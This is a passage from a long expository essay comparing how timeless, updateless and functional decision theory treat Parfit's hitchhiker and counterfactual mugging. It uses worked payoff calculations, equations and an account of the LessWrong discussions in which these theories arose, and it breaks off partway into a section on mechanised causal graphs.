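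Either expectation is self-fulfilling. A hitchhiker who is certain that she will pay compares −1,000 with −1,000,000, so she pays. If she is instead certain that she will refuse, she compares −1,000,000 with 0 and refuses. The driver, the payoffs and the decision rule are the same in both cases, but the driver takes 99 in 100 hitchhikers who are certain they will pay and only 1 in 100 who are certain they will refuse.

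Yudkowsky's 2010 paper offers a partial answer. He argues that an agent does not know her decision as a logical fact as long as she sees even the tiniest chance that further thought will change it. This keeps *q* above 0, but if the driver is wrong once in a hundred times, the agent needs to have given paying a probability of more than 1%.

The answer works much better against the argument from an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With a driver that accurate, she switches to refusing at a *q* that is also about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so any ordinary doubt about her own decision is enough for her to pay. The argument for refusal succeeds if she updates after intervening, but it does not show that she must follow that order.

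TDT still has the agent update on what she observes before she decides, so it is not an updateless theory. The difference matters in counterfactual mugging, where the agent learns the result of a fair coin toss before deciding whether to pay, because no output of hers could have changed how the coin landed.

### The kind of mistake the driver makes

The switch at 1% depends on the assumption that the driver errs in both directions, occasionally taking people who would refuse to pay and leaving people who would pay.

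Now suppose that he reads the hitchhiker perfectly with probability 0.98, and that with probability 0.02 he is distracted and tosses a coin to decide whether to take her. He still takes 99% of payers and 1% of refusers, so the two drivers have the same record. But if he was distracted and took her because of the coin toss, he would have done so whatever her output was. Once she knows that he took her, she can be sure that he would also have taken her as a payer, and paying is worth exactly −1,000. The probability that he was reading her, given the ride, is 0.98*q* / (0.98*q* + 0.01), and in that case she would have died if her output had been to refuse.

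At *q* = 0.01, that probability is about 0.495. Refusing is worth about −495,000, so she pays, whereas she refused with the first driver. With the distracted driver, she refuses only if *q* is below about one in 100,000. A hitchhiker who is completely certain that she will refuse still does so, but refusing is now better than paying by only $1,000.

The accuracy figure alone therefore does not determine what she should do. She also has to know what a driver who took her *would have done* if her output had been different. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper allows the arrow from an agent to an imperfect predictor to be represented by either a table of probabilities for each prediction given each output, or a mechanism that combines the output with a separate error variable. Either works for the original Newcomb problem. A hitchhiker who learns from her rescue before she intervenes needs the mechanism,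 because both drivers have the same table.

### What Yudkowsky's rule settles

Yudkowsky evidently wanted TDT to recommend payment, and his reasons fit an agent who recomputes the rescue much better than one who holds it fixed. In the discussion below his 2009 post, he wrote that TDT "should give the same answer at different times", and that this was what made it timeless. An agent who holds the rescue fixed gives different answers, because in the desert she wants to be someone who pays and in the city she refuses to pay.

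The post also treats precommitments as a wasteful second-best, and the need for them as a sign that a theory lacks reflective consistency, meaning that an agent who could rewrite herself would not want to keep the theory. It claims that TDT is reflectively consistent on problems where the payoff depends only on the type of decision the agent makes, not on the algorithm that produces it. The driver cares only whether the hitchhiker will pay, not why, so the hitchhiker's problem appears to belong to this class. If TDT told the hitchhiker to hold the rescue fixed, she would want Carlsmith's bomb strapped to her arm before the ride, just as followers of CDT and EDT do.

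The 2010 paper gives another reason. Yudkowsky objects to imagining that the same computation has different results in two places, as a causal theorist does when he imagines Andy taking one box while the copy takes both. He also objects to imagining worlds that are merely very improbable, and says that if his way of drawing the arrows makes such worlds probable, someone will have to find a better one. A hitchhiker who holds the rescue fixed and imagines refusing is imagining a world in which the driver certainly misjudged her, however rarely he misjudges anyone. Yudkowsky also says that the difference between probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 0 should rarely change which act an agent prefers. TDT would break this principle too if it recommended paying a perfect driver but refusing to pay one who is wrong once in 10¹⁰⁰ trips.

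One of Yudkowsky's arguments for TDT applies less well to the hitchhiker. He counts it as a virtue of the theory that an agent can test its predictions by trying a different act just once. In the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who tries taking both boxes finds B empty, as TDT predicts. But a hitchhiker who tries refusing in the city is still there afterwards with her thousand dollars, as CDT and EDT predict. The test favours TDT only if each trial begins in the desert, where nearly everyone who is going to refuse gets left behind. That is probably the fairer test, since Yudkowsky speaks of repeating an act on similar problems, and a trial that begins in the city leaves out almost all the travellers who died because they were going to refuse.

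These considerations show what Yudkowsky was aiming at, but they do not supply the missing steps. The 2010 paper states its decision procedure informally and postpones the formal algorithm, because Yudkowsky wanted to add steps related to ratifiability, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's requirement that an act must still look best once the agent supposes she has decided on it. Ratifiability alone would not help the hitchhiker, since both acts meet the requirement in the calculation above.

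The paper also does not specify how an agent should assign prior probabilities to the outputs of computations. Yudkowsky regards that question as independent of the decision procedure, and in Andy's case it is, because his 60% drops out of the calculation. But the hitchhiker's *q* affects the calculation, because it determines what she learns from the ride. If she forecasts herself well, *q* depends on what the rule will tell her to do, which in turn depends on *q*.

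Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2009 that timeless decision theory had "visible incompletenesses" in how to draw graphs for computations that are uncertainly correlated, or that reason about one another without exact simulation. The hitchhiker's forecast of her own decision and the driver's prediction of it can both be such computations. He added, fairly, that CDT was no better off, because its defenders took as given what would happen if an agent chose differently.

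TDT therefore fails in Parfit's hitchhiker under riceissa's second formula, in which the agent updates after intervening. This failure does not follow from Yudkowsky's own formula, which more naturally describes updating first. On that reading, the agent pays unless she was already nearly certain that she would refuse.

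## How updateless decision theory pays, and what this case had to do with its origin

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the hitchhiker pays no matter what she expected herself to do beforehand. She evaluates her response to being in the city using the probabilities she held before the driver looked at her, whereas a follower of TDT uses the ride as evidence about the driver.

### Dai's procedure

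Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post of 13 August 2009, describes the theory, although the name came later. Dai was thinking about artificial agents, so he asked his readers to imagine being a program with source code S. The program receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The question is what would follow if S returned Y when given X.

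Some of what follows is purely mathematical. Any program that calls S with the input X will receive Y. If another piece of code always gives the same results as S, the programs that call it will receive Y as well. To get from mathematics to the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S as one of its parts. The agent doesn't know exactly which program the universe is, so it has a list of candidates. In the simplest case it gives each candidate a fixed weight, which works as a prior probability, and a value to each way the candidate might run. It then decides as follows:

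1. It receives the input X.
2. For each possible output Y, it works out how each world program would run if S returned Y for X.
3. It multiplies the value of each run by the weight of the program and adds up the results.
4. It returns the Y with the highest total.

Dai's general formula is to choose the Y that maximises

Σ P<sub>Y</sub>(E) U(E),

where E is a list of how all the world programs run, U(E) is the value of that list to the agent, and P<sub>Y</sub>(E) is the probability of the list if S returns Y.

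The input X determines only which calls to S the agent is answering. The agent never revises the weights because of it.

Dai gives an example in which an agent like this still learns. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw S has to give the probability that the next ball is red. S should first answer 0.5 and, after one red ball, 4/9, just as if it had updated. Its answer to the input "one red ball so far" affects its score only in worlds where the first ball was red, so the best answer overall is the one that does best in those worlds. S can find that answer without setting the probability of the other worlds to zero.

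Dai therefore lets the agent ignore a world program if it meets two conditions. The program must never give S the input X, and how it runs must not depend on S's output for X in any other way. The hitchhiker's problem meets the first condition but not the second. In a world where the driver leaves her behind, she never receives the input "I am in the city", but he left her because of what he thought she would do if she did.

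### The hitchhiker as a program

Dai's post does not work through Parfit's hitchhiker, but his method is easy to apply to the case. The program below returns the hitchhiker's payoff, and S is her decision function.

```
def world(driver_is_right):
    forecast = S("I am in the city")
    if not driver_is_right:
        forecast = opposite(forecast)
    if forecast == "refuse":
        return -1000000     # left in the desert
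    if S("I am in the city") == "pay":
        return -1000
    return 0
```

The program calls S twice with the same input, once for the driver's forecast and once at the cash machine. It reaches the second call only if he gives her the ride. With a driver who is right 99% of the time, the two versions of this world have weights of 0.99 and 0.01:

| Output for "I am in the city" | Driver is right (0.99) | Driver is wrong (0.01) | Weighted total |
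|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | −10,990 |
| Refuse | −1,000,000 | 0 | −990,000 |

The totals are the values of the two policies in the desert. Unlike an agent who follows CDT or EDT, the updateless agent gets the same totals at the cash machine. In the desert, she can ask what she should do if she ever receives the input "I am in the city", and she does the same sum when she receives that input in the city. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, likewise describes her policy as a mapping from seeing the city to paying, which she has no reason to recompute when she arrives. She doesn't need Carlsmith's bomb, and she is telling the truth when she tells the driver that she will pay.

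UDT does not require her to doubt that she is in the city. If a stranger at the cash machine offered her a bet on where she was, she would bet on the city, because her answer would matter only in worlds where she had got there. She can also ignore the worlds in which nobody drove past. She dies in those whatever her decision function returns, so they lower the totals for paying and for not paying by the same amount.

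This calculation does not use *q*, the probability she assigned beforehand to paying, though *q* could lead a follower of TDT to refuse. Under UDT she needs to know only the driver's record, not how he makes his mistakes, so the totals are the same for the distracted driver who sometimes tosses a coin.

She does have to know that the driver's forecast depends on her output. If she thought he was judging her by her sandals, she would refuse to pay under UDT too. Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for estimating how other computations depend on S, and he left open how to build one.

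The theory also restricts what she can care about. U assigns a value to how whole worlds run and has no term for "me, here, now". Dai's later post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* points out that UDT thereby assumes an agent without indexical values (values that depend on who, where or when one is), although human beings seem to have them. Dai's formula cannot express the preference of a traveller who cares only about the person now standing at the cash machine, and not at all about how she would have fared in a world where the driver left.

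In Dai's first version, the agent chooses its output for one input at a time. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai revised it in February 2010 so that the agent compares whole policies. The hitchhiker has only one input that matters, so she pays under both versions.

### Counterfactual mugging

In July 2009, a few weeks before Dai's post, Yudkowsky published *Timeless Decision Theory*, a post listing decision problems for which he had no general theory. He named Parfit's hitchhiker separately, as one of three problems that his theory already handled. The others were Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do so.

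The first problem on the list is counterfactual mugging. Omega, an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. It had decided before the toss to ask her for $1,000 if the coin came up heads, and to give her $1,000,000 if it came up tails, but only if it predicted that she would have paid on heads. The coin came up heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

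Vladimir Nesov had introduced the problem that March in *Counterfactual Mugging*, with stakes of $100 and $10,000. In his version, the agent hears about the game and the result of the toss only after the toss, and she will never meet Omega again. She therefore has no chance to commit to paying beforehand. The hitchhiker does have that chance, because she knows the driver's terms before he decides whether to rescue her.

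Suppose that Omega never errs. The agent could calculate the value of paying in three ways:

- **Without updating.** Heads and tails keep their probabilities of one half. An agent who would pay can expect 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500, and one who would refuse can expect 0. She pays.
- **Holding the observation fixed.** She considers only cases in which the coin came up heads. Paying is worth −1,000 and refusing 0, so she refuses.
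- **Learning from the observation and then recomputing.** Omega's prediction depends on her output, but the coin does not, so it is still heads whether she pays or refuses, and the million is still out of reach. She again compares −1,000 with 0 and refuses.

The results for the two problems are as follows, with *q* = 0.5 in the hitchhiker's third calculation:

| Method | Hitchhiker: value of paying and of refusing | Mugging: value of paying and of refusing |
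|---|---|---|
| Without updating | −10,990 and −990,000: pay | 499,500 and 0: pay |
| Holding the observation fixed | −1,000 and 0: refuse | −1,000 and 0: refuse |
| Learning, then recomputing | −10,990 and −990,000: pay | −1,000 and 0: refuse |

Only the third method separates the two problems, and it does so as Yudkowsky reported in July 2009. We would expect him to have had trouble with both problems if TDT had told agents to hold their observations fixed, and with neither if it had been updateless. His explanation also fits. He wrote that when Omega asks for the money, he already knows that the coin came up heads, and so that he won't get the million. He wanted to decide as if he did not know this, but he had no formal way to do so.

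This is good evidence about the theory Yudkowsky had in mind, but weaker evidence about the theory he wrote down, because he reported his results without showing how he derived them. More than a year later, LessWrong contributors still disagreed about what TDT implied. In the November 2010 thread *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, one contributor called the theory underspecified and reported that Nesov thought it could be set up by hand so that the agent paid, while others were sceptical.

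Yudkowsky had no doubt that the agent should pay, since a person who expected many such problems and could rewrite herself would make herself someone who pays. He therefore took the mugging to show a gap in his theory.

### Whether the driver's mistake is like a coin toss

The hitchhiker problem had arguably already exposed that gap. The driver is fallible, and whether he misjudges a particular traveller is a matter of chance, like a coin toss. On this view, his error corresponds to the fall of Omega's coin, the two problems must be answered the same way, and anyone who wants to pay the driver reliably has to stop updating.

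The argument works for a traveller who was nearly certain that she would refuse to pay. Under TDT, she takes her rescue as a sign that the driver misjudged her, and keeps the money. Having learned how a chance event turned out, she now gives little weight to the far more numerous cases in which he judges correctly and paying saves her life. The agent who has seen heads disregards tails in the same way. Under UDT, both agents still count the cases that their observations seem to have ruled out, so both pay.

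One can turn the hitchhiker's problem into a counterfactual mugging. In this version, the driver who is sometimes distracted admits when they reach the city that he never looked at her face and took her on the toss of a coin. On his attentive days, he rescues only travellers who would pay *even after hearing such an admission*. A policy of paying is then worth −10,990 and a policy of refusing −990,000, so a follower of UDT pays. A follower of TDT who learns from the admission and then recomputes finds that no decision of hers could have changed the toss. She compares −1,000 with 0 and refuses, as she would refuse Omega.

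If the attentive driver instead asks only whether she would pay someone who *had* read her face, her response to the admission doesn't affect whether he rescues her. UDT treats "in the city, and he read my face" and "in the city, and he tossed a coin" as separate inputs, so she can respond to them differently, and she pays in the first case and refuses in the second.

But the driver in the standard problem admits nothing. The hitchhiker sees only that she is in the city, and unless she was almost sure that she would refuse to pay, the most likely explanation is that he judged her correctly. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent is told how the coin landed, and heads rules out the million whatever she expected to do.

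If neither predictor ever errs, an agent can pay the driver and refuse Omega while applying one consistent rule. The hitchhiker then knows that her rescue was not the driver's mistake. As long as she gave paying some probability above zero, a follower of TDT who redoes the calculation after the rescue finds that paying is worth −1,000 and refusing −1,000,000, so she pays. Omega's infallibility doesn't change the other agent's answer. She has still seen heads, and her third calculation still gives −1,000 for paying and 0 for refusing, so she refuses.

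The hitchhiker's problem shows that a traveller who treats the rescue as fixed when deciding whether to pay will probably die, but not that she has to stop learning from what she sees. UDT does have an advantage over TDT here, because a traveller who follows UDT pays a fallible driver however likely she thought she was to pay. With a driver who is wrong once in a hundred times, though, the advantage matters only to a traveller who was about 99% sure that she would cheat him.

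### Where the idea came from

The main events, most of them in Rice's timeline, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March 2009 | Nesov introduces counterfactual mugging |
| July 2009 | Yudkowsky describes the hitchhiker as solved by TDT and counterfactual mugging as unsolved |
| 13 August 2009 | Dai publishes the first version of UDT |
| 18 February 2010 | Dai revises UDT to compare whole policies |
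| 2010 | Yudkowsky's paper on TDT appears |
| June 2012 | Dai lists the problems that motivated UDT |

Dai's first worked example in August 2009 was counterfactual mugging. In the discussion below *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky first wrote that he still did not know how to handle that problem, because an agent who has seen the coin no longer gives heads a probability of one half. Dai answered with a point from the post that Yudkowsky had missed, which was that his agent does not update and keeps its original probabilities whatever it sees. After thinking it over, Yudkowsky wrote that there might be an argument that forced one to accept Dai's theory, namely that an agent who expected counterfactual muggings would want to behave this way. He congratulated Dai on perhaps having solved one of the open problems Yudkowsky had named, which did not include the hitchhiker.

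Yudkowsky also described a consequence of UDT that he called a huge bullet to bite even by his standards. Suppose that a coin toss decides how many copies of someone there will be. On tails there will be one, in a red room. On heads there will be one in a red room and a googolplex in green rooms. If she follows UDT and wakes up in a red room, she will act as if tails had a probability of only 50%, because her response to seeing red affects one person in each case and the two cases have equal weight. Yet seeing red might seem to be overwhelming evidence for tails, since on heads almost every copy sees green.

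Dai credited Nesov with solving counterfactual mugging without updating. Nesov said that he had been discussing the approach for months and had constructed the mugging specifically to show where it applied well. Another contributor wrote that he and a colleague had noticed much the same rule about four months before Nesov posted it. They had not written it up properly, partly because it did not explain how to reason about logical uncertainty or about algorithms that refer to each other's output. Gary Drescher said that his book *Good and Real* contains a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent should give up $1,000 even though the large box is empty. The book also contains a less formal argument for keeping the original probabilities of a coin toss.

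Dai himself came to updateless decision theory differently, by thinking about the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists physically. If that is so, he asked, what could the consequences of a decision be except logical ones? He remembered posting a similar idea to a mailing list in 2001, and Rice's timeline includes a 2006 email that Dai later described as a "proto-UDT". Both are older than Yudkowsky's version of the hitchhiker.

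Dai's list of June 2012 agrees with this account. It includes Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and counterfactual mugging, but not Parfit's hitchhiker. It also includes puzzles about copies and self-location, such as Sleeping Beauty, in which a woman wakes without knowing whether she has been woken before.

Yudkowsky mentions the hitchhiker in the August 2009 discussion, in a remark about an agent who follows CDT and can rewrite her own code. If at seven in the morning she expects to face Newcomb's problem or Parfit's hitchhiker, she will switch to TDT for every case in which the predictor examines her code after seven. Yudkowsky was using the hitchhiker as a reason to give up CDT, and did not suggest that it was also a reason to go beyond TDT.

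The hitchhiker may have influenced UDT indirectly. Dai said that he was trying to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own, and the hitchhiker was one of the cases that had made people there dissatisfied with CDT. It later became a standard test for the newer theories. According to Rice's timeline, Daniel Hintze compared CDT, EDT, TDT and UDT in 2014 on the hitchhiker and on a problem that resembles counterfactual mugging. The harm from updating is also easier to see in the hitchhiker, where the agent who updates in the wrong way dies, than in counterfactual mugging, where the agent who refuses Omega just keeps her money. That may be why people came to associate the hitchhiker with the origin of UDT. But in 2010, a contributor to *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* described counterfactual mugging as the accepted argument for preferring UDT to TDT.

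## How functional decision theory arrives at payment

A hitchhiker who follows functional decision theory (FDT) pays the driver, for almost the same reason as one who follows UDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. The agent uses a graph with a variable for the output of her own reasoning, as in TDT, and does not revise her probabilities when she sees where she is, as in UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares combine these ideas in one equation, which shows what she does with the fact that she is in the city.

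### Where the observation goes

Written out in full, their equations for CDT and FDT are:

- CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax<sub>*a*</sub> E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax<sub>*a*</sub> E(*V* | do(FDT(<u>*P*</u>, <u>*G*</u>, <u>*x*</u>) = *a*))

*V*, E, "do", ACT and OBS have the same meanings as before. The other symbols are:

- *P* is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in her model of the world.
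- *G* is a graph showing which variables depend on which. For CDT, its arrows represent causation. For FDT, they also represent logical and mathematical dependence.
- *x* is what she observes, here "I am in the city".
- argmax<sub>*a*</sub> picks out the act *a* for which the expression after it is highest.
- FDT(<u>*P*</u>, <u>*G*</u>, <u>*x*</u>), with underlines, is a variable in her model. It stands for the output of her own decision function when its inputs are *P*, *G* and *x*.

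FDT therefore appears on both sides of its equation. On the left it is the act she chooses, and on the right it is a variable she sets to "pay" or "refuse" while deliberating. She can use a variable for her output before she knows its value, just as someone can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum. Her model must also contain a description of itself, which a standard technique from mathematical logic makes possible.

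One of the two differences between the equations is that a follower of CDT sets her act, whereas a follower of FDT sets the output of the function that produces the act. Soares and Levinstein summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." This difference alone is enough to make a follower of FDT take one box in the original Newcomb problem.

The hitchhiker's case also depends on the other difference, which is that the FDT equation has no condition OBS = *x*. The observation appears only as an input to the agent's decision function, so it determines which variable she sets. On seeing the city, a follower of CDT discards every case in which she is somewhere else, while a follower of FDT keeps those cases and sets the variable for her response to "I am in the city".

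### Setting the output to "pay" and to "refuse"

To apply the equation to the hitchhiker, assume that she says yes in the desert whatever she is going to do, and treat her forecast, her face and the driver's judgement as a single prediction. Her graph then has six variables:

1. **Output**: what her decision function returns for "I am in the city". She sets this one.
2. **Accuracy**: whether the driver reads her correctly, which has a probability of 0.99.
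3. **Prediction**: what the driver expects her to do. It depends on her output and his accuracy.
4. **Ride**: whether he takes her. It depends on his prediction.
5. **Act**: what she does at the cash machine. It depends on her output, but only if she got the ride.
6. **Payoff**: it depends on the ride and the act.

She first sets the output to "pay" and follows the arrows, then does the same for "refuse":

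| Output | Driver reads her | He predicts | Ride | Act | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Correctly | Pay | Yes | Pays | −1,000 | 0.99 |
| Pay | Wrongly | Refuse | No | None | −1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | Correctly | Refuse | No | None | −1,000,000 | 0.99 |
| Refuse | Wrongly | Pay | Yes | Keeps the money | 0 | 0.01 |

Paying comes to −10,990 and refusing to −990,000, so she pays. UDT gives the same totals.

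An agent following FDT does not revise her estimate of the driver's accuracy after the rescue, as a follower of TDT might. Her earlier estimate of how likely she was to pay doesn't matter either, because she replaces that probability when she sets the output of her decision function.

### Fiona and the two full boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the transparent Newcomb problem rather than applying their equation to the hitchhiker. In their example, Fiona, who follows FDT, can see that box B contains the million dollars.

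Fiona's graph has two output variables, one for her response to a full box B and one for her response to an empty one. The prediction depends only on her response to a full box, because that is all the predictor asks about. The prediction then determines whether she sees a full or an empty box, and so which of the two outputs determines what she does.

She sees a full box, so she sets her response to a full box. She also needs to know what she would do if box B were empty, because that can happen whichever output she sets. Let *q* now stand for the probability she gives beforehand to taking both boxes in that case. Her options are worth:

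- Taking only box B: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000*q* = 990,000 + 10*q*
- Taking both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000*q* = 10,010 + 990*q*

Taking only box B is better by at least 979,010, whatever *q* is, so she leaves the thousand behind.

The correct value of *q* is 1. If Fiona found box B empty, she would be setting the variable for her response to an empty box, and no arrow leads from that variable to the prediction. She would lose nothing by taking the thousand, so she would take it. What she sees therefore affects what she does, even though she never revises her probabilities. With *q* = 1, the totals are 990,010 and 11,000. Subtracting 1,001,000 from each gives −10,990 and −990,000, which are the hitchhiker's totals.

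The expression Yudkowsky and Soares print for this case mistakenly includes the condition OBS = full, which their general equation for FDT does not have. They cannot have used the printed expression to get their figures, which include cases where Fiona finds box B empty. They also write that she does not respond to observations by conditioning on them.

The slip matters because the extra condition would reverse the advice. Fiona would then consider only the cases in which she sees a full box, so she would take both boxes, as CDT and EDT agents do, and the hitchhiker would refuse to pay.

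### What she imagines when she imagines refusing

At the cash machine, the hitchhiker knows she is in the city. But when she considers refusing to pay, she imagines a world in which she is probably still in the desert. In that world, her decision function returns "refuse" for the input "I am in the city", but she is not in the city to act on it. The output affects her only because the driver foresaw it.

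Yudkowsky and Soares answer the worry that this is a delusion by distinguishing what an agent believes from what she imagines to compare her options. They liken the imagined worlds to notes on scratch paper, which she makes from her beliefs and then throws away. Asked what would have happened if she were going to refuse, the hitchhiker would say that the driver would almost certainly have left her behind.

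The hitchhiker still pays on reflection, even though she is almost certain that she is someone who pays, and so that the driver judged her correctly and she is safe. She cannot assume she would also be safe if she refused, because her safety depended on her being someone who pays. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar answer to the objection that Fiona, in the original Newcomb problem, could take both boxes once she is sure that box B is full. However sure she is, she is sure *because* her function returns "one box". To imagine taking both, she has to imagine the function returning something else, and then the box is probably empty.

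Fiona reasons this way even when she can see that the predictor has made a mistake. In another of their examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will cost Fiona $1,000,000 unless she sends $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that Fiona will pay, and wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. Fiona values paying at −1,000 and refusing at 0.0009 × (−1,000,000) = −900, so she refuses, even though the blackmail letter in her hand proves that the blackmailer misjudged her and that refusing will now cost her $1,000,000.

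### Choosing an act or a whole policy

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy and then does what it prescribes for her observation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a general reason for choosing policies. An agent who does so can always adopt the policy of doing what would look best after updating, but an agent who updates first cannot always act as the best policy prescribes.

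For the hitchhiker, the two versions of FDT are the same, because she has only one observation to plan for.

Fiona has two observations to plan for and therefore four policies. In the version of the transparent Newcomb problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she can still choose her responses separately. In Drescher's version, which rewards only agents who would leave the thousand behind whatever they saw, she can't always do so. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time in either version, the policies are worth:

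| If B is full | If B is empty | Yudkowsky and Soares's version | Drescher's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take only B | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Take only B | Take both | 990,010 | 10,990 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | 10,010 | 10,010 |

Suppose that in Drescher's version Fiona expects to take both boxes if B is empty. She then decides to take both if B is full as well, because that gives her 11,000 rather than the 10,990 she would get by taking only B. This makes taking both the better response to an empty box. By choosing one response at a time, she can get stuck with a policy worth 11,000, whereas an agent who compares whole policies chooses the one worth 990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of a difference between these two methods only in problems with several agents, but here it arises with a single predictor.

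### An output that the function does not have

Functional decision theory tells the hitchhiker to pay only if her graph has an arrow from her output to the driver's prediction, and someone has to draw that arrow by hand. Without it, the probability of a ride, *r*, does not depend on her output. Paying is then worth −1,000*r* − 1,000,000(1 − *r*) and refusing is worth −1,000,000(1 − *r*), so the same equation favours refusing by 1,000*r*. This graph would be right if the driver judged travellers by their footwear. The graph is an input to the equation, so she cannot use the equation to work out which graph is right.

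The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal relationships from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for the other kinds of dependence that FDT needs. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

The difficulty comes from the problem of counterpossibles, since to evaluate refusing, the hitchhiker must suppose that her function has an output it does not have. She cannot avoid this by asking what would happen if she used a different function, an option Yudkowsky and Soares consider, because the driver predicts the function she really has. She would have to imagine him predicting as though her real function behaved like the substitute, which again means supposing that it has an output it does not have.

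They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, and give several reasons:

- Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.
- The agent does not need a theory of every impossible supposition. She only has to answer questions such as "How would this driver's prediction change if my function had a different output?"
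- People already do this fairly well. They notice when someone is predicting them and consider how their choices bear on the prediction.
- CDT has a similar problem. In a deterministic world an agent can perform only one act, so a follower of CDT also compares her act with others that could not have happened.

The point about people is the most persuasive for the hitchhiker, since almost anyone can see that a good judge of character would have left a cheat in the desert. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker, because a mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false does not yet know whether it is, while the hitchhiker may be almost certain that her function returns "pay" and still has to suppose that it doesn't. The parallel with CDT is also imperfect. Her hand could move differently in a consistent world with a slightly different past, but no consistent world contains the same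 function with a different output for the same input.

### Attempts to build the graph

Soares and Fallenstein explain why the graph is hard to build in general. If the agent modelled the world at the level of molecules, she would have to work out which of them were carrying out her algorithm. She would need to recognise copies that were written in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately disguised. She would also have to deal with imperfect copies, such as an opponent who does what she does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The hitchhiker can skip this work only because the problem's description includes how well the driver predicts her.

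Another method needs no graph. The agent treats the whole environment as a program and searches for proofs of statements such as "if my algorithm returns 'pay', the payoff is −1,000". She goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and stops at the first one she can prove some policy achieves.

But in standard logic, a false premise implies anything. Suppose the driver never errs and the hitchhiker's program does nothing but return "pay". An adviser using the method can prove that her program does not return "refuse", and therefore that if it returns "refuse", her payoff is 0. Since 0 is the best payoff on the list, the adviser concludes that she should refuse.

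An agent who applies the method to herself avoids this particular trap. If she could prove that she would not choose some policy, the method would make her choose it, so no such proof exists if her logic is consistent. But she would need unlimited power to search for proofs, and Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory version of the method for cases that involve probabilities, such as a driver who is right 99% of the time.

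In 2024, Kocurek argued that the problem of counterpossibles can be solved, and proposed a way to reason about them. Someone who supposes that a function returns something it does not return can be understood as changing what her words mean. She considers interpretations that make the supposition true, and checks whether they also make the conclusion true. Schwarz had worried that supposing a contradiction could give a statement and its negation a probability of 1 each, when the two should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent's word "not" may change its meaning under the supposition while the theorist's does not, and that the rules of probability need to hold only for the theorist's. But he grants that his theory is incomplete, because it does not determine which interpretations are reasonable. It therefore does not settle whether the driver's prediction should change along with the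 hitchhiker's output.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a later post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, sets the general problem aside. It ignores counterpossibles and gives no abstract definition of when two algorithms are the same.

*Operationalizing FDT*, another post on the forum, addresses the problem directly, with Parfit's hitchhiker as its main example. When a follower of CDT intervenes on her act, it makes no difference whether she first forgets everything that depends on it, because those things are in the future and she has not seen them. But the hitchhiker has already seen that she is in town, which depends on her output, and she pays only if the intervention includes forgetting this. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equation, she never conditions on the rescue, so she has nothing to forget.

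*Operationalizing FDT* starts from the idea that one could infer the graph's arrows from patterns of dependence and independence among logical facts, as with physical facts. An agent might find these patterns in the probabilities she assigns to logical facts, but she would have to use probabilities from before she learned the facts, since a fact she is certain of no longer correlates with anything. A logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, might provide these earlier probabilities. Another proposal is to treat two facts as connected if an argument for one makes it easier to write an argument for the other, which would work even for facts she already knows. None of these proposals is complete, and the post's final version of FDT still has a step that relies on intuition.

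## What changes if functional decision theory updates on the rescue

FDT differs from CDT in tracking logical dependence and in not updating on the observation. The hitchhiker pays because of the second difference. If she updates on the rescue, she refuses to pay, even though she understands exactly why the driver took her. An agent who doesn't update pays even if she considers only causal dependence.

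### A node for the act and a node for the rule

In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction are correlated although neither causes the other, so an ordinary causal graph needs a common cause, such as the agent's "predisposition". MacDermott and colleagues replace this with the agent's decision rule, which is more definite. In their "mechanised" graphs, each ordinary variable has a second variable that determines how the ordinary variable responds to whatever it depends on. For the agent's act, this second variable is her decision rule, and an arrow leads from it to the predictor's way of making predictions.

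In the hitchhiker's case, the act is paying or refusing at the cash machine, and the rule is "if in the city, pay" or "if in the city, refuse". Because she has only one observation to plan for, a rule is the same as a policy. The rule affects her payoff through what she does at the cash machine and through the driver's judgement, which determines whether she gets the ride. The ride affects her act, since she sees the city before she acts, but her act has no causal effect on the ride.

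### Six theories and their verdicts

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two axes. One is how the agent evaluates an option. Under an evidential theory she does so as in EDT, and under a causal theory as in CDT. Under a functional theory she intervenes, as in CDT, but in a "logical-causal" model, where changing what a program returns changes it everywhere the program runs.

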